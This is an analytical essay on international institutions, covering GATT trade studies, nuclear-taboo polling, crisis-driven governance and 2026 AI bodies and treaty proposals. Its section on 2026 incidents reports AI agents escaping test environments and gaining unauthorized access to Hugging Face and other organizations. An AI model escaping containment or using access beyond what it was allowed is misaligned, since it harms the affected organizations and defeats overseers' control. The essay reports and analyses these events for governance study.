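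Polls show that American support for the atomic bombings of Japan has fallen since the war. In August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of them. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 35 per cent called them justified, 31 per cent said they were not, and the rest were unsure. But Sagan and Valentino's results suggest that people who regret an attack in the distant past might still support a new one if American soldiers were dying.

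People's willingness to support a nuclear attack seems to vary a lot with the enemy and with how researchers describe the choice. Hatred of Iran might explain much of the support in the Iran experiment, according to War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, and people's written answers often mentioned retribution. Charli Carpenter, who replicated that experiment with Alexander Montgomery, objects on the blog Duck of Minerva that careful experiments leave out much of what would happen in a real crisis, such as public debate and legal arguments. Carpenter also cites a later survey about North Korea in which 77 per cent of Americans opposed killing civilians.

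It is also unclear what public attitudes imply about leaders. A president decides whether to use nuclear weapons after hearing from advisers, allies and officers, none of whom appear in the surveys. The results suggest that American public opinion would not reliably stop a president who wanted to use these weapons, but they don't show that presidents lack moral objections of their own. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) offers more direct evidence, from the records of 26 war games that American officials and experts played between 1958 and 1972. Pauly found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents that had none. But people might act differently in a real war, and players may behave more cautiously when colleagues are watching.

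If there is a taboo against using nuclear weapons, the postwar settlement is only partly responsible for it. The UN gave governments a place to argue that nuclear weapons were different from others. In 1961 the General Assembly declared their use a crime against humanity, by 55 votes to 20 with 26 abstentions, but the United States, Britain and France voted against it. Protest movements and fear of fallout probably did at least as much to shape opinion.

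### How much did GATT increase trade?

World trade grew quickly after 1948, and people long assumed that GATT was a major reason. Rose (2002), in *Do We Really Know that the WTO Increases Trade?*, tested this with a gravity model, which predicts that two countries trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart. In simplified form:

ln(trade) = a × ln(GDP₁ × GDP₂) − b × ln(distance) + c × (both in GATT) + other factors

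The coefficient *c* measures how much more two GATT members trade than the other factors in the model predict. Those factors include a shared language, border, currency or colonial history. Rose used data on 178 countries and territories from 1948 to 1999. Trade rose after countries joined GATT, but *c* was close to zero once the model took the other factors into account. The method could find large effects elsewhere. For example, tariff preferences that rich countries gave to poor ones appeared to more than double trade.

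Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz (2007), in *Institutions in International Relations*, replied that Rose had wrongly counted most of GATT's non-member participants as outsiders. Most colonial powers applied GATT to their colonies, and many of those colonies kept applying it for years after independence without formally joining. Other countries, such as Japan in 1953, took part provisionally while they negotiated membership. All these participants received GATT's lower tariffs and had to offer them in return.

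Counting unofficial participants as outsiders would hide GATT's effect on trade even if GATT worked well. Suppose a pair of members trades 141 units, a pair of real outsiders trades 100, and a pair of unofficial participants trades 150. If four in five of the pairs counted as outsiders are really participants, the supposed outsiders trade 140 units on average, and membership seems to make almost no difference.

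Goldstein and colleagues first repeated Rose's test with their own data and also found little effect. When they counted everyone who took part in GATT, trade between two participants was about 43 per cent higher than between two outsiders, and trade between a participant and an outsider was about 22 per cent higher. They also added data for 1946 and 1947 to compare GATT's founders before and after it began.

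The estimated effect fell from 136 per cent in the first two years to 93 per cent after the 1951 round of tariff cuts and 26 per cent after the 1967 round. It was negligible after the WTO replaced GATT, but by then few countries were left outside to compare with. The early figures also need caution, because many of the founders were European countries whose trade the war had wrecked, and some of that trade would have recovered quickly anyway.

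Later studies still disagree, even though they use better methods.

| Study | Period | Estimated effect on trade between two members |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 1948–1999 | None |
| Goldstein and colleagues | 1946–2004 | +43%, including unofficial participants |
| Esteve-Pérez and colleagues | 1948–2013 | None in the main model |
| Felbermayr and colleagues | 1980–2016 | +38% to +101% |
| Larch and colleagues | 1980–2016 | +140% |

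Esteve-Pérez, Gil-Pareja and Llorca-Vivero (2019), in *Does the GATT/WTO promote trade?*, agreed with Rose, finding no effect even when they counted unofficial participants. But their main method gives the most weight to pairs of countries that trade a lot. When they measured trade as a share instead, so that small countries counted for more, they found signs of a benefit. Felbermayr, Larch and colleagues (2022), in *On the Heterogeneous Trade and Welfare Effects of GATT/WTO Membership*, also found that poorer countries tended to gain more, while some members' exports fell.

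A more basic disagreement is about what to compare. A GATT member generally has to offer a tariff cut to all other members, so joining may increase its trade with nearly everyone. Esteve-Pérez and colleagues gave each country a separate baseline for its exports and imports in each year, which removes the effect of many changes in its economy but also removes any general increase in its trade. Larch, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the trade effects of GATT/WTO membership*, included the goods that each country sells at home, so their method can detect whether a new member starts to export more to everyone and sell relatively less at home. They estimated that membership increased trade between members by 140 per cent and trade with non-members by 72 per cent.

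This is a good reason to prefer the more recent positive estimates to a finding of no effect, but not to accept the figure of 140 per cent. Two of the four authors work at the WTO, and Felbermayr and colleagues got considerably lower averages with similar methods. Both studies also start in 1980, so they mostly measure what happened to countries that joined late. Goldstein and colleagues still provide the best evidence for GATT's first decades.

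### Where the evidence is strongest

The evidence is strongest for peacekeeping after civil wars, which studies using different methods have found makes renewed fighting less likely. GATT probably increased trade too, but estimates of how much vary too widely to put much confidence in any single figure. The change in states' use of conquest is large and well documented, but its cause is disputed. A rule against annexation may have contributed, but nobody has separated its effect from those of American power and nuclear weapons.

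The evidence is weakest on whether the UN has helped prevent another world war, which was its founders' main concern. Great powers have avoided one for eighty years, but this could be partly luck, and deterrence explains it at least as well as the Charter does. The UN may still have reduced the risk. A reduction from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent would be extremely valuable, but the record since 1945 is far too short to detect it.

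## Could a crisis make strong AI institutions possible? Evidence from earlier crises

The League and the UN both came out of world wars, and some people who study AI expect strong international rules for it to emerge similarly, after a crisis. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for Chatham House, a London think tank.

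Wilkinson and colleagues think rules are lacking because the governments that matter most have stronger reasons not to act, rather than because nobody foresaw the need for them. The United States can regulate its own AI companies, so it has little reason to bind them by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Many smaller countries care more about getting the technology than about controlling it. A crisis could change these incentives, for example if AI failures froze financial markets, an autonomous weapon started a conflict, or people lost control of an AI system. Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis, but they want governments to prepare for one because the chance to make new rules may be short.

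### Four earlier crises

Chatham House studied three crises, including the financial crisis of 2007–08. During that crisis, central banks and finance ministries lent emergency money, guaranteed banks and bailed some out. The G20, a group of large economies, became the main forum for coordination, and governments turned an existing body into the stronger Financial Stability Board. New international rules, called Basel III, made banks hold more capital. Regulators also began scoring the largest banks, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision.

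The WannaCry attack of May 2017 used ransomware, software that locks a computer's files until the owner pays. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's hospital groups in England and cost roughly $8 billion worldwide. A researcher stopped it by buying a web domain. Britain then centralized its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally.

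Covid-19 did far more harm. The official death count is more than 7 million, and estimates of the true toll run from 19 to 36 million. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency in January 2020 but could not make governments follow its advice, and rich countries competed for vaccines. Chatham House concludes that the pandemic produced little or no durable international machinery. This is slightly too harsh. The result was small for so many deaths, but it included binding amendments to the international health regulations, which took effect in 2025.

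The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, which Chatham House also mentions, had the fastest result. Within five months, governments agreed on two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping countries that suffer them.

| Crisis | Main victims | International body already in place | Agreement on the cause | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Soviet Union and Europe | IAEA | Enough to act | Two conventions in five months |
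| Financial crisis | Most rich economies | Basel Committee, G20 | Partial | Capital rules and a stronger board |
| WannaCry | Scattered, in 100 countries | UN expert group on cyberspace | Fairly clear | Almost none |
| Covid-19 | Every country | WHO | Disputed | Amended regulations, a weak treaty |

Chatham House says the response to the financial crisis succeeded because it met four conditions: harm to all the major powers, institutions that already existed, a clear understanding of the problem, and enough concentrated authority to act fast. The wider evidence fits these conditions only loosely. Chernobyl barely affected the United States, yet it led to the quickest agreement. The harm was uneven in 2008 too, when Canada had no bank failures. The official American inquiry into the 2008 crisis split six to four over its causes, so governments may need to agree only on the immediate problem,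 which in 2008 was that banks had stopped lending to one another.

All four crises also fell within the work of an existing international body. When the WannaCry attack happened, a UN group of government experts was already negotiating rules for cyberspace, and it broke up without agreement six weeks later. Chatham House attributes the weak international response to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or prepared procedures, but whether the major powers want an existing body to succeed seems to matter more. That is hard to judge until the body has succeeded or failed.

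Reforms made after a crisis can also erode. In 2018 the US Congress freed many mid-sized banks from the strictest rules it had passed after the financial crisis. One of those banks, Silicon Valley Bank, collapsed in 2023.

### Treaties made without a catastrophe

Cases that all begin with a crisis cannot show that a crisis is necessary. Wilkinson and colleagues write that durable regimes "rarely emerge through foresight alone", and at least two important treaties can be used to test this claim.

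Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine troops had fired over the heads of a British party. The treaty froze the existing claims and barred new ones, banned military bases and nuclear explosions, and allowed inspectors to visit any station at any time. Scientists from the twelve countries had just spent a year and a half working together on a worldwide research programme, and their governments wanted to keep the Cold War out of Antarctica. No disaster prompted the treaty, which has been in force for 65 years.

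The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon. Fear played some part in it, since an American nuclear test in space had damaged several satellites in 1962, a few months before the Cuban missile crisis. But there had been no catastrophe in space. The treaty has held so far, though in 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit, and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban.

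Scientists have sometimes acted early too. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organization RAND, describes how biologists in the 1970s stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In 1975 about 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume. The pause held everywhere, but a later attempt at self-restraint failed. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known about the project and had not stopped it.

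Chatham House itself praises the Kigali Amendment of 2016, an agreement that followed no disaster. The amendment phases down hydrofluorocarbons, climate-warming gases used in refrigerators. A full draft existed for years before enough governments were ready to accept it.

A catastrophe is therefore not necessary. But countries gave up fairly little in the two treaties on Antarctica and space, because Antarctica had little military value and missiles on the ground were better weapons than bombs in orbit. Companies and governments already expect enormous gains from AI, so the treaties give more reason to hope for narrow bans on uses that nobody badly wants than for limits on the most capable systems.

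### The conditions of 1945

A crisis might still fail to produce strong AI institutions if the other conditions that helped in 1945 are missing. Prepared plans are the easiest of these conditions to check. American and British officials arrived at Dumbarton Oaks in August 1944 with government drafts that already shared the same main outline. In March 2026 Chatham House was still urging governments to start drafting treaties that they could adopt quickly in an emergency. It wants them to settle the core obligations in advance and write the rest in separate parts that they could combine to suit the particular emergency.

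No country is as dominant in AI as the United States was in 1945. The United States leads China, and both are far ahead of everyone else. Wilkinson and colleagues put recent American investment in AI at $110 billion a year and Chinese investment at $98 billion, although the American figure covers only private money. Vermeer doubts that any country could keep the most advanced AI to itself, because American leaders hoped to do that with the atomic bomb and lost their monopoly in four years. But dominance explained little about which settlements lasted, so this may be the least serious difference.

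The lack of an alliance is more serious. The victors of 1945 had spent years planning campaigns and sharing supplies. The closest equivalent between the United States and China is very new. At a summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also planned regular talks, which the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the dialogue had started (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Later that month, the two presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. But neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep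 humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

These steps went further than Wilkinson and colleagues expected in March, when they said talks on global governance were at a standstill. They are still much closer to a telephone line than to an alliance. Washington's main coalition on AI, Pax Silica, aims to secure supply chains with friendly countries.

The planners of 1945 were also replacing the League of Nations, which was discredited and which few people wanted to defend. There has never been a worldwide AI regulator, so nobody would lose a job or a seat if governments created one, but its designers would have no earlier failure to learn from.

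American support for an AI treaty, which would need 67 votes in the Senate, also looks weak. Both houses of Congress had endorsed a postwar organization two years before the Senate approved the UN Charter. By contrast, American officials have recently argued against international AI rules, and AI bills have made little progress in Congress.

Finally, governments owned the dangerous technology in 1945, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI today. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the largest cloud companies may spend $527 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026, or about $1.4 billion a day. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for its first two years, equal to about two hours of that spending. Governments can inspect these companies without outspending them, but they need the legal power to examine AI systems and staff who understand them. State ownership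 of atomic energy was also a political choice, made in the United States when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and gave a government commission ownership of all the country's fissionable material.

Vermeer argues that AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons even if governments took over the companies. Nuclear controls work mainly because inspectors can track physical things, such as uranium, missiles and test explosions, whereas trained AI models are files that people can copy. The US government tried for years to restrict the spread of encryption software, which is also easy to copy, and failed. Vermeer therefore expects the nuclear approach to suit AI only if AI needs large resources and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Advanced chips and data centres are the obvious candidates.

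None of the six conditions of 1945 is fully present. A crisis could produce domestic consent within weeks, and might persuade governments to take control of the technology. But it is much less likely to quickly produce tested drafts, trained inspectors or rivals who are used to working together.

### How long agreement takes

The UN Charter took effect in October 1945, about 45 months after serious drafting began in Washington in early 1942. Negotiators sometimes move much faster. The comparison is rough because the starting points below are different kinds of events.

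| Agreement | Starting point | Agreed text | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | American drafting, early 1942 | June 1945 | About 41 |
| Antarctic Treaty | American invitation to talks, May 1958 | December 1959 | 19 |
| Outer Space Treaty | American and Soviet drafts, June 1966 | December 1966 | 6 |
| Chernobyl conventions | Accident, April 1986 | September 1986 | 5 |
| Basel III | Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | December 2010 | 27 |
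| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Decision to negotiate, December 2021 | May 2025 | 41 |

The two quickest negotiations started from existing texts. The UN General Assembly had adopted the main principles for outer space in 1963, and the IAEA had published guidelines on reporting accidents and giving help in 1984 and 1985. These short negotiations are therefore evidence for preparing early, even though one followed a disaster.

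If governments started work on an AI institution in December 2026 and took as long as the founders of the UN, they would finish in September 2030. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial, deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, November 2026). By the end of 2027, the negotiators would be about twelve months into the work. At that stage in the UN's planning, the State Department had not yet sent Roosevelt its preliminary draft.

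The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait, and gave 2040 as a median date for full automation in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). That would leave more than thirteen years, about three and a half times as long as the UN took. But Erdil also saw about a 20 per cent chance before 2029 of an intelligence explosion, in which AI becomes better than any human expert. Even this relatively sceptical forecast therefore leaves a sizeable chance that a schedule like that of the 1940s would be too slow.

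The two forecasts are about different milestones, and neither predicts when governments will be willing to agree. We can still work out how early preparation has to begin:

months of work before the crisis = months needed in total − months the window stays open

If an agreement takes 45 months and governments stay willing to compromise for 12 months after a crisis, work has to begin 33 months before the crisis. For a crisis at the end of 2028, that would have meant starting in about March 2026. If good drafts and existing institutions cut the total to 24 months, governments could start as late as December 2027. AI could also speed up the drafting, but this might not save much time, since disagreement among leaders prolonged the arguments over the veto.

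### What the incidents of 2026 set off

Two recent incidents give some evidence of how governments react to smaller shocks. In July 2026 the American company OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic, another American AI company, said that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three organizations.

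The European Union (EU) has taken the most concrete action. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the European Commission's AI Office, which considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests asked, among other things, whether the companies test models in environments the models cannot break out of. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. The Commission itself has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

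The AI Office could act because the EU had passed its AI Act in 2024 and the office's enforcement powers had begun on 2 August 2026. This supports Chatham House's view that crises usually activate existing procedures instead of creating new ones. It also shows a weakness of preparing in advance. The act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so it is unclear whether the law covers them. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question in October, and some lawyers think the law does not apply.

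The United States had no comparable law. In August the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, in part to learn why it had not noticed the activity sooner (House Homeland Security Committee's *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026)). Members of Congress also proposed several bills. One would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down models that the department considered too dangerous. Another would give a standards agency a year to write security guidelines for AI agents, and following them would be voluntary for most organizations.

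Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) described Washington as slow to respond. The same week, American officials urged other G20 members to regulate AI lightly. The incident channel with China came two months after OpenAI's disclosure, but ABC News did not link the two.

By Chatham House's criteria, these incidents were unlikely to change much. Nobody died, only a few organizations were harmed, and the companies that ran the tests held most of the evidence. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how governments would react to a disaster, but they are a reason to doubt that a few alarming failures will be enough to produce international rules.

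### Objections to waiting for a crisis

The most serious objection is that people might not recover from the crisis. Governments survived every past crisis that researchers can study, so researchers cannot use those cases to estimate the chance of not recovering from an AI crisis. If people permanently lost control of a powerful system, they would have no chance to write better rules afterwards. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of recovering from the first major AI crisis is 80 per cent, and the chance that governments then respond well is 50 per cent. The chance of a good outcome is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. Preparing treaties could raise the second figure to 90 per cent and the total to 72 per cent, but only preventing the crisis or limiting its damage can reduce the 20 per cent chance of not recovering.

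Wilkinson and colleagues could fairly answer that they recommend preparing for a crisis rather than waiting for one. Some of their proposals, such as shutdown procedures and better monitoring, would also make a crisis less likely or less harmful. The objection is stronger against people who put off rules that governments might accept today because they expect a crisis to make better ones possible.

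Crises also tend to concentrate power. Chatham House counts this as an advantage, because a few officials can act without waiting for everyone who might object. It recommends that governments define in advance what would trigger emergency powers, and keep those powers subject to the courts and public scrutiny. An expiry date would also help limit them. A week after the attacks of September 2001, Congress authorized military force against those responsible and set no end date. Later presidents used the authorization against groups that had not existed in 2001. Like GATT and the IMF's quotas, a measure that stays in force by default can last long after the circumstances that produced it have changed.

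Countries that have no say in the decisions may also have to live with the results. Chatham House notes that rich countries wrote most of the new financial rules after the 2008 financial crisis, although the crisis had hurt poorer countries too.

An AI crisis might also leave one country far ahead of the others. In the earlier numerical example of Ikenberry's bargain, the leader does better with rules (104 units, compared with 95 without them) because it expects to weaken. If it expected to stay equally strong, it would get 65 in each period without rules, or 130 in total, and would have no reason to bind itself. American leaders in 1945 knew that other countries could eventually build the bomb. A government that believed its lead in AI was permanent might prefer to dictate terms.

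Finally, governments may disagree about what happened. Establishing the facts can also take too long, as it did for the League in Manchuria. Disputes over the origin of Covid-19 made cooperation harder, and Chatham House considers crises with contested origins among the least likely to produce good rules. An AI failure could be even harder to explain, because the company involved would hold most of the records and a rival government might suspect sabotage. Chatham House suggests joint investigations, and cites a cyber threat that Britain and the EU jointly attributed to Russia in 2024. But Britain and the EU already trusted each other's evidence. American and Chinese investigators would find it much harder to agree on the cause of a disaster involving one of their own companies.

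## AI bodies and draft agreements as of late 2026

Governments have started building AI institutions without waiting for a disaster. In 2025 and 2026 they created a scientific panel, a yearly conference and an intergovernmental organization, but gave none of them the power to inspect a laboratory or order a company to stop. The European Union has stronger powers, but only over companies that sell in its market. Researchers have drafted much more ambitious agreements in case governments suddenly want one.

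### The UN's panel and Dialogue

*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a General Assembly resolution adopted without a vote, created both UN bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They write one "non-prescriptive" report a year on existing research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies and others for up to two days a year. Neither body may deal with military AI.

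American acceptance lasted less than six months. When the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It lost by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, according to the UN. The American delegate said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Inquirer reports. China's delegate urged the panel to concentrate on capacity-building (helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI). Two of the panel's 40 experts are American, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

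The panel is better protected than the WTO's Appellate Body because the Assembly appoints its members by vote, so the United States could not keep its seats empty. But the resolution gave the panel and the Dialogue no budget of their own. The UN secretariat has to support them "within existing resources" and with voluntary donations, while unpaid dues force it to cut posts.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the UN (2026) expects the first full report in 2027. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-chair of the panel, warned that science cannot yet guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The experts also noted that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and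 colleagues (2026), adds that the co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicize the evidence. According to the panel's report, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. An agreement that left out either country would therefore miss a large part of what it was meant to govern.

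The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues describe all 193 UN members as taking part, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In earlier consultations, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The meeting produced a non-binding summary by its co-chairs.

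The Dialogue will hold its second session in New York in May 2027, but its future after that is unclear. Participants in the Brookings discussion believed it had a mandate to meet only once more. The resolution provides for yearly meetings without an end date, but it specifies venues only for 2026 and 2027 and lets the Assembly reconsider both bodies in a review of the UN's digital agreements. If the Assembly makes no decision, governments could reasonably disagree about whether the Dialogue continues.

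### The organization in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental organization based in Shanghai that is to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The announcement mentions no inspections or binding rules.

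The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Iran, Vietnam and others signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026). The foreign ministry's spokesman said then that China was still working to get the organization running, and that it would concentrate on practical help for developing countries.

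The United States has not joined. Its own coalition, Pax Silica, had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026, but it is based on a non-binding declaration. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups.

### European powers and the talks on weapons

The EU is the only one of these authorities that can punish a developer. The European Commission can now fine companies, evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale, as The Next Web reported in August 2026 in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* The American and Chinese governments have no vote on these rules, but their companies must follow them to sell in Europe. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court, and legislators can change the law. In 2026, legislators postponed a different part of the law, the obligations for high-risk uses of AI, by 16 months.

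Governments discuss military AI in a separate forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, its members agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), governments left open whether the text would be legally binding. The United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Members decide by consensus, so either country can block the result.

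| Body | Members | United States and China | Strongest power | Staff | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | US voted against it; China takes part | A yearly report | Borrowed from the UN | A majority of the Assembly |
| Global Dialogue | All UN members | Open to both; US sent an adviser | A summary | Borrowed from the UN | A majority of the Assembly |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding states | China only | Promoting cooperation | Still being set up | China, in practice, as host and sponsor |
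| EU AI Office | 27 EU states | Neither, but their companies must comply | Fines and limits on sales | More than 125 in 2025 | EU courts and legislators |
| Autonomous weapons talks | More than 125 states | Both | Drafting a text | Borrowed from the UN | Any member |

Only the EU's office has the trait that best predicted survival in Debre and Dijkstra's data, a permanent staff of more than 50. The UN bodies have worldwide membership and a broad mandate, and they decide by majority vote, all of which probably help in the long run. But they lack their own staff and money, and the support of the UN's largest contributor. The Shanghai organization has a broad mandate, members in several regions and a rich sponsor. China's support alone could easily sustain it for decades, but wouldn't make it useful. It probably gains little from the benefit of overlap that Reinsberg found, because that benefit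 depended on shared members, and the United States and China have mostly built separate bodies.

### MacAskill's convention

None of these bodies could quickly become a strong regulator, so several researchers have designed agreements from scratch. MacAskill's proposal is unusual because it tries to create an opportunity for a new settlement deliberately. *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, his research note for Forethought, starts from the possibility that AI will speed up technological development as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, perhaps within months or a few years.

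Governments would first agree on signs that this was beginning, such as scores on AI tests, investment and economic growth. These would only be guidelines, and a panel of experts would decide when the threshold had been crossed. The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month at that point and holding a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds and the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

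The plan's threshold is cleverly timed. It should come late enough for politicians to take the danger seriously, but early enough that other countries could still hurt the United States by stealing its models, withholding equipment or, at the extreme, threatening nuclear retaliation. In Ikenberry's terms, the leading state would bargain while it was still vulnerable.

But one month is very short. The San Francisco conference took two months and the Chernobyl conventions took five, even though both started from existing texts. MacAskill expects much of the drafting to happen beforehand, as it often does with national constitutions, and would let the convention continue if it needed more time. Drafting beforehand would solve the problem if governments actually did it, but continuing the convention depends on the United States agreeing to extend a pause just when AI is becoming most valuable.

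Enforcement is harder still, because the United States might soon be so powerful that nobody could make it keep the treaties. MacAskill replies that it might keep them anyway, or that the treaties could move all further development into an international project. Only the second reply really addresses the problem. A reader of the note raised a different worry, that the panel might declare an explosion that was not happening, or that governments might neglect gradual harms while waiting for one that never came.

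MacAskill also cites the UN as a case where other countries accepted a text that the United States wrote almost entirely. This overstates the American role, since British officials shaped the Charter's outline and the Soviet Union shaped its voting rule. Smaller partners may therefore expect more influence than the plan gives them.

### "Intelsat for AGI" and its votes

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes the kind of project that such a convention might create. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The proposed project is modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites.

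Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would need its permission for any training run of their own above 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Countries outside the project that respected this limit would get a share of the profits and access to some of its models. Those that did not would lose all trade in AI.

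Countries would vote in proportion to their ownership shares, and companies could own shares but not vote. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

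Without the second condition, the founders' condition, the United States could reach two-thirds on its own. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, at most 77 per cent of the ownership would carry votes, and the American 52 would be at least 67.5 per cent of them. Under the founders' condition, the United States would still need five of the other eight. But the draft treaty that Forethought attached to the proposal leaves this condition out, so it could give the United States control of the decisions the plan is supposed to share.

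Even if the drafters fixed that, the United States could still seize the computers on its soil once the project succeeded, much as the consultants of 1946 feared that a government might seize an atomic plant. Forethought proposes putting half the data centres in other founding countries, giving every founder's leaders a switch that can shut them down, and encrypting the model so that it takes two-thirds of the founders to unlock it. These safeguards would be stronger than anything available for uranium, but Forethought is unsure whether splitting up an encrypted model is technically feasible.

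It is also unclear why Washington would accept so much when it could go ahead alone. Forethought lists shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips as reasons, and adds that the other founders could refuse to sell the machines that make advanced chips. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents limited foreign influence as the plan's main attraction, because the United States would still run the project day to day. China could join later, but not as a founder. Forethought does not currently plan to continue this line of work, so the draft treaty may stay as it is.

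### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organization, wants governments to stop the most advanced AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council governing the agreement, and would press other countries to join.

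The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Under Forethought's project, runs would need permission only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the level at which this ban would start. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the ban would allow.

Governments would enforce these limits by tracking new chips from the factory, searching for existing ones and requiring every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. An inspector who found a large unregistered cluster would not have to work out what its owner intended, because the cluster itself would be illegal. This was also the best idea in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, whether or not Scher and colleagues had it in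 mind.

Better algorithms would steadily weaken a limit on computation. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under the ban in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to prohibit some research as well and to let the council lower the thresholds. But prohibited research is much harder to detect than a building full of chips, and the proposal relies partly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find it.

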